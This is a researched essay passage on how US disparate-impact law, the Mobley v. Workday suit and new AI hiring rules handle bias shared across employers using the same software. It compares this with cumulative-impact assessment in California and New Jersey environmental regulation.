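Four Black employees who had failed Connecticut's examination sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of those who had passed, using a process that the appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme. The state promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 White candidates (13.5%). It argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

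In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, the state's argument that promoting enough Black employees overall excused a promotion exam that Black candidates failed at a higher rate. Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of race, and other people's promotions did not remedy the harm to the four Black employees who sued after failing the exam. The state still had to show that the exam measured skills a supervisor needed.

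A vendor's pooled selection rate, such as the one that hid the gaps at individual Pymetrics positions, is also a kind of bottom line. Under *Teal*, favourable results later in the same competition cannot excuse an unfair test, so favourable results for different people applying for different jobs at other companies seem an even weaker excuse. This argument extends *Teal*, which concerned a single employer and a single job, and it supports the Pymetrics researchers' recommendation that auditors measure impact separately for each position.

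A disparate-impact plaintiff shows that their group did worse and asks the court to infer that they were among the victims, without proving that the employer mistreated them personally. Justice Powell therefore argued in dissent that plaintiffs who rely on group figures must let the employer answer with group figures. The majority replied that each person has a right to compete on job-related criteria, and that the group's pass rate is only evidence that the criteria are suspect. Powell's argument is strongest for steps within one employer's process, where the same group competes for the same jobs. It gives little support to combining figures for warehouse jobs with figures for finance jobs.

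Vendors have two other ways to limit the effect of *Teal*. The examination in *Teal* was a pass-fail barrier, so an employer might argue that a score is different if recruiters treat it as one factor among several. The strength of that argument depends largely on whether recruiters actually read the applications that the software did not recommend. Under the Guidelines, agencies also will not usually take enforcement action if the total selection process for a job has no adverse impact. Someone who failed at one step can still sue, but may have to do so without the government's help.

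### Burdens that appear only across employers

Suppose ten small employers use the same program, and each screens 50 people from group A and 50 from group B. The program passes 25 from A and 19 from B at every employer. The impact ratio is 0.76, but the gap is only 1.2 standard deviations, so each employer can say that it may be due to chance. Across all ten employers combined, the gap is 3.8 standard deviations, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

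The Guidelines contain a provision that fits this case well, though it was written with paper tests in mind. If an employer's own data suggest adverse impact but cover too few people to be reliable, an investigator may consider how the same procedure performed in similar circumstances elsewhere. An applicant would need the vendor's records to use this provision, and rescinding the Guidelines would remove it.

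A plaintiff suing a larger employer does not need data from other employers. In the original ten-employer example, a plaintiff could show a highly statistically significant gap at any one of them. But a case against one employer would cover only a tenth of the total gap. It would also look the same whether or not all ten rejected the same people, because the doctrine compares selection rates and does not account for systemic rejection.

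In some cases the harmed group has no disparate-impact claim. As in the earlier example, two colleges can each make offers to equal shares of two groups and still leave a larger share of one group with no offer, because the colleges agree more often about applicants in that group. Neither college has used a practice with a disparate impact, and no plaintiff can challenge their combined decisions as one defendant's practice.

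Courts have reason to be wary of statistics that combine many jobs or employers. The workers in *Wards Cove* pointed out that the canneries' unskilled jobs went mostly to non-White people and the better jobs mostly to White people. The Court held that this imbalance alone could not establish a case, because it might have many innocent causes. A gap across an industry could likewise reflect who applied for which jobs. When employers share a program, an analyst can avoid this problem by comparing selection rates for the same model and similar jobs. Plaintiffs would still need a defendant, and *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending suit against a maker of hiring software, is testing how far applicants can sue a vendor directly.

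Even a perfect count would not help people who share no protected trait, because disparate-impact law covers only harm to protected groups. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other statutes add traits such as age and disability. Creel and Hellman's imagined Williams College graduates would have no claim unless the rule against them also disproportionately excluded a protected group. The Pymetrics researchers point out that agencies cannot use discrimination law to investigate systemic rejection that does not follow a protected trait.

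### Justifying a rule and proposing a better one

An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related "for the position in question". A model that one company's staff helped to train could meet this test at that company but fail it at another. The Guidelines allow an employer to rely on a validation study done elsewhere, but only if the jobs involve substantially the same work. That limit would matter for the Pymetrics models that more than one company used.

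How much evidence an employer needs is disputed. Under the Guidelines, an employer can validate a selection procedure by showing that higher scores go with better job performance, and the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for that kind of study. Under the lead opinion in *Watson*, employers need not produce formal validation studies, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's syllabus. According to Spiropoulos's *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, early decisions after *Griggs* placed a heavy burden on employers, and later ones moved away from it.

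The Office of Legal Counsel now proposes a very light standard for justifying a hiring practice. It would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are job-related, and would hold an employer liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job. Pymetrics models favor applicants who play its assessment games the way current staff do. That resemblance would probably be enough to justify the models under the light standard, whereas a more demanding standard would require evidence that such applicants do the job better.

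If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. Suppose 70% of the people one model selects turn out to be good employees, and its impact ratio is 0.75. For a second model, the figures are 69% and 0.90. *Inclusive Communities* describes an alternative as a practice that has less impact and "serves the entity's legitimate needs", which the second model arguably does. The Office of Legal Counsel requires an alternative to work equally well at no greater cost, so the employer could reject the second model because its share of good employees is one percentage point lower.

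The stricter version relies partly on *Wards Cove*. But the 1991 amendment directs courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. The Office of Legal Counsel can answer that *Wards Cove* took its wording from the lead opinion in *Watson*, a year earlier. However, only four of the eight participating justices supported that part of *Watson*.

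An employer can also define its need in a way that determines in advance which model meets it better. With the hospital risk score, which model was better depended on whether the aim was to find expensive patients or sick ones. Title VII does not govern patient care, but employers face the same kind of choice when they decide whether a "good employee" is someone who sells more, stays longer or resembles the existing staff.

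Plaintiffs also have trouble proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Computer scientists have methods of searching for one, but the vendor holds the training data. Even the Pymetrics researchers, who had millions of records, could not tell whether one was available, because they had not seen how the company developed its models. An employer that only licenses the software may be able to switch vendors but not to change the software. If competing products share the same bias, there may be no alternative on the market.

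### The quota objection and the replies

Critics argue that employers will hire by race to avoid lawsuits, because almost every requirement affects groups differently, validation is expensive, and an employer with a racially balanced workforce has less to fear. The standard example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which White candidates had done better, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit. Justice Scalia warned that the doctrine would eventually conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

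The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the EEOC's version of the doctrine is unconstitutional and that disparate impact should be used only to uncover probable intentional discrimination. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly. Few claims about copied algorithms would survive this approach, because an employer that buys a popular product usually has an ordinary business reason for doing so.

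Defenders of disparate-impact law can reply that the statute already lets employers justify or replace the practice instead of using quotas. Title VII also states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. *Teal* further weakens the incentive to use quotas, since promoting more Black candidates at the end did not protect Connecticut. However, the Guidelines strengthen that incentive by being lenient towards employers with balanced totals. *Griggs* imposed liability despite a finding of no intent to discriminate, and Congress later wrote that doctrine into the law. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick describes the new opinion as a shift in the federal position, not a change in the statute.

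The Office of Legal Counsel argues from employers' incentives and past cases, without data on how often employers respond with quotas. Its worry about quotas is still relevant to software, because vendors can easily adjust a model's results by race. The 1991 amendment prohibits using different cutoff scores for different races, which is the crudest method. *Ricci* allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Constraining models during training, as Pymetrics does, looks closer to that kind of design than to discarding test results. The Office of Legal Counsel would be less tolerant, since it regards even neutral changes as discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance.

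Critics and defenders also disagree about whom the doctrine protects. Several legal scholars have argued that White people and men cannot bring disparate-impact claims. The Office of Legal Counsel says they can, citing a passage in *Griggs* about preferences for any group, "minority or majority". If the Office is right, employers could also face claims from White or male applicants over models like those that Gao, Jiang and Yan tested, most of which favoured women and applicants with typically Black names.

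### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

The equivalent theory in European and British law is *indirect discrimination*. The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers an apparently neutral rule that would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Britain's Equality Act 2010 likewise allows such a rule only if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither law sets a numerical threshold like four-fifths.

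In Europe, the employer has to prove this justification, including that a less harmful method would not have been enough. In the United States, the applicant must prove that a less harmful alternative exists. The European rule is better suited to software, because the employer can ask its vendor for information that an applicant cannot obtain.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil-service test that older and ethnic-minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. It held that claimants need not explain why a rule disadvantages their group, which makes it easier to challenge a model whose workings are obscure. Claimants must still challenge a rule that a particular defendant applied to them, so a burden that arises only from the combined decisions of several employers is as hard to challenge as in the United States.

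## Who enforces the law on shared algorithms now

Applicants who cannot prove a shared burden by suing one employer might do better to sue the vendor that supplies all the employers. The main test of this idea is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco. The case has become more important because the federal agencies that could have brought similar cases are abandoning disparate impact.

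Workday's software collects job applications and helps employers assess them. The company says more than 11,500 organisations use it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of recent court filings. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports figures from a Workday witness whom the plaintiffs cite: in 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product and made more than 27 million offers.

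Derek Mobley, who filed the suit in February 2023, is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests nobody had read it. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so a program could infer his race and age.

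A hundred rejections alone are weak evidence about the software. On the 2024 figures, about 7.6% of applications led to an offer. If each application independently had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who made 100 applications would get no offers. If the jobs were more popular and the chance were 2%, about 13% would get none. Mobley's case therefore depends on how the software treats groups of applicants.

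### Treating a vendor as the employer's agent

Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was neither, because it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this, so his disparate-impact claims could proceed.

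Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but its customers do not. The customers did not intend to discriminate, so it seems that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor were liable as their agent. If the tool were widely used, the same gap in the law would exist for every customer at once.

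Lin reasoned that Workday would not be liable if its software only applied criteria an employer had chosen, like a spreadsheet the employer used to sort people by age. Under the agent theory, a vendor is therefore responsible only for what its own system contributes, which is also the part its customers have in common. Employers remain liable too, even when they delegate decisions to a vendor.

In the ruling, Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations were plausible. She dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. Workday had cited an appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not liable as agents, but that decision did not address outside companies.

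### What the applicants must have in common

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally as a *collective action*, in which people with similar claims can choose to join one suit. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were not recommended by its AI. Workday objected that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. Lin replied in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to withhold notice from the people affected. More than 15,000 people have joined.

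Members of the collective can have different qualifications and numbers of rejections, as long as the same evidence can prove or disprove the case for all of them. They must use that evidence to show that Workday's AI recommendations have a significant adverse effect on applicants over 40, identify the practice responsible, and show that it causes the effect. Lin found this possible because all the members had allegedly gone through one recommendation system. She defined the injury as having to compete on unequal terms, so members do not have to show that they would have got the job. Their qualifications would matter later, when the court considered damages.

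The women who sued Wal-Mart were not allowed to sue as a group, largely because thousands of managers had made the pay and promotion decisions. Judge Lin quoted a passage from the same judgment indicating that applicants who all faced one biased test could sue together. She also accepted that a system's effect could vary between employers, as long as statistics showed a net effect.

A net figure could also work against the applicants. If the software marked older people down at 60 employers and up by the same amount at 40 others of equal size, the overall gap would be a fifth of the gap at the first 60. That might be too small to win the case, even though older applicants at those 60 had a strong complaint.

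The May 2025 decision used a lenient standard, and its only immediate effect was to have eligible people notified of the suit. Now that the parties have exchanged much of their evidence, the court will look more closely. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

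Workday mainly argues that its customers do not share one system. According to Bot Mutiny, the company divides the software into three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Two companies built these features using different data, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. This is a serious objection, because even the Pymetrics models, which all used the same games, varied widely between positions in how they treated groups. The plaintiffs would have a better answer if they could show an effect for a single feature across all the employers that enabled it.

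Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it looks because most applications fail with or without AI. If the software cut older applicants' chance of an offer from 8% to 6%, they would fail 94% of the time instead of 92%, a difference too small to detect from individual accounts.

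The age claim also has a legal weakness. Federal appeals courts in Atlanta and Chicago have held that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin has ruled that applicants can bring them. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could therefore reject the claim after years of argument about the statistics.

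### Who holds the evidence

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most members of the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused any gap.

The plaintiffs had tried to get better data, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used them to give legal advice. Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not oblige it to disclose the results.

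Beeler also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' records of applicants. Workday stores the records, and its contracts let it release them under a court order, but she found that this did not give it the legal right to obtain them on demand. Some customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution.

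The plaintiffs won access to demographic reports about Workday's workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. Those reports might show that the company had reason to suspect a disparity, but they cannot replace records of who applied to other employers and what scores they received.

A year earlier, Lin had expected that Workday could probably access the data, and that graduation dates would often be available to estimate age. But an analyst needs the applications to use those dates. Pymetrics chose to share its records with researchers, whereas a vendor defending a lawsuit has an incentive to withhold its records, and the privilege ruling strengthens that incentive. Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that companies run bias tests under lawyers' direction to keep the results confidential.

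### How one state's law can follow a vendor's software

On 22 June 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs bring claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday had argued that the law did not apply when the company screened people outside California for jobs outside the state. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin found it enough that Workday allegedly designed, controlled and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters.

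Workday also argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own part in hiring. Applicants may therefore be able to sue a vendor under state law without first winning a case against each employer. If higher courts agree, California's law could cover a California vendor's software wherever its customers use it. A vendor based in a state with weaker laws would not face the same risk.

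Lin also kept a disability claim, in which one plaintiff alleges that the software could infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, without ruling on its merits. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false and that its technology considers only job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

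### What federal agencies have stopped doing

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. It also directed the Justice Department to begin repealing disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

Even before the order, the EEOC had never sued an employer over its use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review. The agency's 2023 settlement with the company iTutorGroup, which many news reports described as the first AI case, involved hiring software that simply asked for applicants' dates of birth and automatically rejected women aged 55 or older, among others. The EEOC did file a brief supporting Mobley.

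The larger loss is the cases the EEOC might have brought. The agency can open an investigation and demand records without waiting for an applicant to complain. This matters for hiring software because, as experts told Reuters, applicants often don't know when an employer is using AI. A private suit cannot begin until a rejected applicant suspects the software and finds a lawyer willing to sue its maker.

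The Justice Department's opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional appeared on 9 June 2026 (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Such opinions guide the executive branch, but courts can disagree. Lin's rulings on Workday since June have continued to use the existing disparate-impact theory.

The planned withdrawal of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines has reached White House review. The EEOC has gone further with its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, which it voted to rescind in October 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The guidance set out good practice for using criminal records in hiring. Many employers share this screening rule even when they don't share software.

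The EEOC has also decided to end the reports in which large employers count their staff by race and sex. It voted to propose this on 21 July 2026 and took public comments until 24 August (Morrissette's *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the change). On 8 December it voted to drop the requirement, which had applied to tens of thousands of companies for 60 years (Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026)). The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not have been used to calculate an impact ratio for a shared program. But they gave the government figures in one format from many employers, which it could have used to choose where to investigate. They were also among the few things the plaintiffs in *Mobley* obtained.

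The retreat has had larger effects outside employment. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules that agencies made under Title VI, so only the agencies could enforce them. The Justice Department repealed its rule in December 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the harm is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Where an agency has repealed its rule, nobody can bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VI. If many schools used one program to predict which pupils would misbehave, and it wrongly flagged Black pupils more often, those pupils' families would have to prove intent or rely on another law.

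The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that sell software as well as those that use it, has also stopped bringing cases based on disparate impact. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency says such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.

### What private plaintiffs can still do

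Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, because an executive order cannot change a statute. Seyfarth warns employers that the EEOC's change of priorities does not protect them from these suits, or from state and local laws that recognise disparate impact. A rejected applicant can sue the employer and, under Lin's reasoning, the vendor.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that civil rights law remains one of the few tools for holding automated hiring to account. She writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the basic legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Private plaintiffs can raise that question in court, but *Mobley* is in its fourth year and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software disadvantages anyone. Employers have received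 hundreds of millions of applications through the software in that time.

### City, state and European rules

Several governments have written rules specifically for automated decisions. They differ in whether anyone must look beyond a single deployer.

| Rule | Status | Does it look across deployers? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 | No, though an audit may pool several employers' data |
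| Connecticut's SB 5 | In effect since 1 October 2026 | No |
| California's employment regulations | In effect since 1 October 2025 | Only through claims against a vendor that acts as an agent |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Since postponed and amended | Partly, because developers had to warn all known deployers of bias |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk hiring systems | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Partly, because providers must monitor their systems after sale |

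Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent audit every year and publish impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not cover age or disability, so the required audit could not have tested Mobley's claims of age and disability discrimination. The law also does not require employers to stop using a tool with a poor ratio. Pooling data from many employers can also hide gaps at individual positions, as it did in the Pymetrics figures.

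The law allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Because the law relies on employers to publish their own audits, it does little if officials rarely notice when one is missing.

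Connecticut's SB 5 prevents an employer from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any US state. But it does not require anyone to find out whether other employers using the same software have the same problem.

California's regulations apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They also make clear that an outside company can be an employer's agent when it performs hiring functions through software, which fits Lin's reading of the law in *Mobley*. The records would help a plaintiff who sues a vendor, but each employer keeps its own, so someone would still have to obtain and combine them.

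Colorado's original law went further by requiring both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and every deployer it knew of. A fault that one employer discovered would have become known to the others. This kind of duty depends on somebody finding the fault first, so it would do little about a gap too small for any one employer to notice.

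The EU AI Act classifies software for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk. The provider of such a system must examine its training data for possible bias, and must collect and analyse data on its performance after sale, including data that deployers supply. Deployers must monitor the system and tell the provider about any risks they find. Once these duties apply, providers will have a legal reason to compare results from many customers, which New York's and Connecticut's rules do not give vendors. But the Act does not require providers to count the people whom several of their customers have rejected, so a provider could comply fully without ever measuring systemic rejection.

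## How environmental agencies assess cumulative burden

Discrimination law and the new rules on automated decisions rarely require anyone to assess the combined effect of several organisations' actions on the same people. Environmental regulators have worked on that problem for decades, because pollution from different factories ends up in the same air.

Suppose a state approves any factory that would add no more than 1 microgram of fine particles to each cubic metre of air in the nearest neighbourhood. One neighbourhood has ten factories that each add 0.9 micrograms, and another has one such factory. All eleven comply with their permits, but people in the first neighbourhood breathe air with an extra 9 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 0.9 in the second. Some real air permits account for existing pollution, but usually one pollutant at a time, and the first neighbourhood may also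 have heavy traffic, contaminated soil and old lead paint.

### From one pollutant to many stressors

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. In 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality wrote regulations for these studies that required agencies to consider "cumulative impact", which could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The regulations guided agencies until 2025, according to the California Attorney General. But the Act does not require an agency to reject a project that has bad effects.

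Regulators have mostly relied on risk assessment to set pollution limits. It estimates how much a given dose of a substance raises a person's chance of illness. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) points out that these assessments often cover one pollutant or one source at a time, and only in air or only in water. They also can't easily account for the health and living conditions of the people exposed.

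Cumulative methods assess many *stressors* together. A stressor is anything that harms people's health or makes them more vulnerable to other harms. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program distinguishes cumulative risk assessment, which calculates the combined health risk from several stressors, from cumulative impact assessment, which also examines how those risks are distributed across groups, places and a person's lifetime. California's working definition of cumulative impacts, adopted in 2005, covers the combined effects of pollution from all sources in a geographic area, taking into account sensitive populations and socioeconomic factors where data exist.

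Speed was another reason to look for a new method. At a workshop for the National Academies' *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2025), the legal scholar William Boyd recalled that when Congress passed the main US chemicals law in 1976, regulators presumed about 65,000 chemicals already on the market to be safe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later took decades to finish assessing a few of the best known, such as formaldehyde. Boyd warned that regulation would become even slower if agencies added cumulative assessments on top of full risk assessments. He suggested screening for many stressors at once and acting when a simple trigger is met. Maryland had a similar delay. According to a study summarised by the Tishman Environment and Design Center, the state's focus on developing tools to measure cumulative impacts led to "paralysis of analysis".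 California and New Jersey avoided this by using fairly simple scores based on data they already had.

### How California scores a neighbourhood

CalEnviroScreen is a scoring tool that California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) first released in 2013. Version 5.0, from July 2026, uses 23 indicators in four components to rank the state's 9,106 census tracts, which typically have 2,500 to 8,000 residents.

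| Component | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 8 | Ozone, fine particles, pesticide use, traffic |
| Environmental effects | 6 | Cleanup sites, polluted rivers and lakes, solid waste sites |
| Sensitive populations | 4 | Asthma, heart disease, diabetes, low birth weight |
| Socioeconomic factors | 5 | Poverty, unemployment, housing costs, limited English |

Race is not an indicator. The indicators come in different units, such as pounds of pesticide and percentages of residents, so OEHHA converts each tract's value to a percentile, the percentage of tracts with a lower value. A tract without a particular hazard, such as hazardous waste sites, scores zero for it.

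OEHHA then averages the percentiles in each component. The first two components, exposures and environmental effects, make up the pollution score. Environmental effects count half as much as exposures because they show that pollutants are present in an area, not that people come into contact with them. The other two components count equally in the population score. OEHHA divides each score by the highest in the state and multiplies it by 10, then multiplies the two results together, so the maximum is 100. The table shows the calculation for an invented tract, using the real state maximums of 82.39 for pollution and 96.71 for population.

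| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Component averages | Exposures 70, environmental effects 55, sensitive populations 80, socioeconomic factors 90 | |
| Pollution average | (70 + 0.5 × 55) / 1.5 | 65 |
| Population average | (80 + 90) / 2 | 85 |
| Pollution score | 65 / 82.39 × 10 | 7.89 |
| Population score | 85 / 96.71 × 10 | 8.79 |
| CalEnviroScreen score | 7.89 × 8.79 | 69.3 |

A score of 69.3 would put the tract in the top 5% of the state. August and colleagues show that a real tract in Parlier, a town southeast of Fresno, is in that group with a score of 60.41. The Parlier tract has little traffic, but its drinking water is worse than that of nearly every other tract, and its poverty rate is at the 98th percentile.

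OEHHA multiplies the two scores instead of adding them because pollution tends to do more damage to people who are already ill or poor. August and colleagues cite research on older women in which the link between fine particles and heart disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. If the invented tract's percentile for toxic releases rose from 40 to 80, its final score would rise by 3.6 points. In a tract with equal pollution but half the population score, the same increase would add 1.8 points. An impact ratio can't capture this difference, because every rejection counts the same whether or not the applicant has savings.

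California uses the scores mainly to direct money. CalEPA's *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026) proposes to designate tracts as disadvantaged if they have the highest 25% of overall scores or the highest 5% of pollution scores. At least 35% of the state's climate investment fund must benefit these tracts and other priority groups, such as low-income households. So far, $9.2 billion of $12.8 billion has gone to projects that benefit them. Regulators have also used the tool to decide where to step up enforcement.

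The score only compares places with each other. If ozone doubled in every tract in California, no tract's ozone percentile would change. Percentiles also ignore the size of differences, so a tract at the 30th percentile is not necessarily three times as polluted as one at the 10th. OEHHA chose them anyway because it trusts the ranking of its data more than the exact values, and because it wanted tracts that do badly on many indicators to score higher than those with a few extreme ones. August and colleagues warn against using the tool to predict the effects of a proposed factory, to measure change over time or to compare streets within a tract.

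### When New Jersey must refuse a permit

New Jersey is unusual in using cumulative burden to decide whether a facility can open. The Tishman Center found 13 states with laws, maps or official guidance on cumulative impacts by 2022, but only a handful of policies that aimed to reduce those impacts through permits.

The state's 2020 law, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the disproportionate environmental and public health impacts of pollution*, applies in *overburdened communities*. These are census block groups, which are smaller than tracts, that meet at least one of three conditions:

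- at least 35% of households have incomes no more than twice the poverty threshold
- at least 40% of residents identify as minority or as members of a state-recognised tribe
- at least 40% of households have limited English proficiency.

Despite its name, this definition does not include any measure of pollution. *Environmental Justice Action Plan* (Perry, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 85% of these communities bear disproportionate stressors, which implies that about 15% do not.

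The law covers eight kinds of facility, including major sources of air pollution, landfills, incinerators and scrap metal yards. It does not cover warehouses, even those that attract hundreds of diesel lorries. An operator needs a cumulative review to open or expand a covered facility, or to renew the permit of a major source of air pollution.

The state's Department of Environmental Protection measures 26 stressors, ranging from fine particles and contaminated sites to flooding, lack of trees and unemployment. A stressor in an overburdened community counts as adverse if it is above the 50th percentile of a reference area, which consists of the communities in the same county or the whole state that are not overburdened. The department then checks whether the community has more adverse stressors than the reference area.

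Suppose a block group is above the threshold for 18 of the 26 stressors. Because each threshold is a median, block groups in the reference area would be above about 13 on average, so this one already has a disproportionate burden. The count treats a stressor at the 51st percentile the same as one at the 99th, whereas California's averages would distinguish them.

The applicant must describe the existing stressors and its own likely contribution to them in an impact statement, and hold a public hearing in the community. According to NJDEP's presentation *Environmental Justice Law & Regulations* (2025), the applicant must also answer every public comment in writing. NJDEP then decides whether the facility can avoid a disproportionate impact.

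| Application | If the facility can avoid a disproportionate impact | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| New facility | The department approves it with conditions | The department refuses it, unless it serves a compelling public interest in that community |
| Expansion, or renewal of a major air pollution permit | The department approves it with conditions | The department can impose further conditions but cannot refuse |

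The test for refusal is whether the new facility, together with the other stressors, would "cause or contribute to" a higher cumulative burden than other communities bear. An operator cannot avoid refusal by showing that others caused most of the burden. Employment law, by contrast, holds an employer responsible only for the disparity that its own practice causes.

The state can also require an operator to reduce burdens that the operator did not create. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *In the Matter of the Adoption of N.J.A.C. 7:1C* (2026) sets out the order in which applicants for new and expanded facilities must propose measures. They start with every feasible way to avoid adding to the stressors, then propose ways to minimise on site what they cannot avoid. Next come measures elsewhere in the community, first against the stressors the facility adds to and then against unrelated ones.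 The last option is any other project that would improve the community's environment. The department might, for example, ask an applicant to route lorries away from homes or switch to electric equipment.

In July 2024 the department approved a standby power plant in Newark with 11 conditions rather than refusing it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Environmental Justice Is Here To Stay (in New Jersey at Least)*. The department acted under an earlier administrative order, not the current rules, so the case is only indirect evidence of how often the rules will stop a project.

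### Industry's objections

Scrap recyclers and a construction-industry group challenged the department's rules, which took effect in April 2023. They argued that the department had gone beyond the 2020 law and that its standards were too vague for a business to know how to meet them. The appeals court unanimously upheld the rules in January 2026.

The challengers said that the law allowed conditions only on a facility's own construction and operation, not requirements to make improvements elsewhere in the neighbourhood. The court replied that the legislature wanted to reduce the burden on these communities and had told the department to consider conditions that would "avoid or reduce" the stressors affecting them. On vagueness, the court noted that applicants propose the conditions first and can get the department's data on the community in advance. This only partly answers the complaint,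 because the department judges each facility individually, so an operator can find out which stressors count but not how much reduction will be enough.

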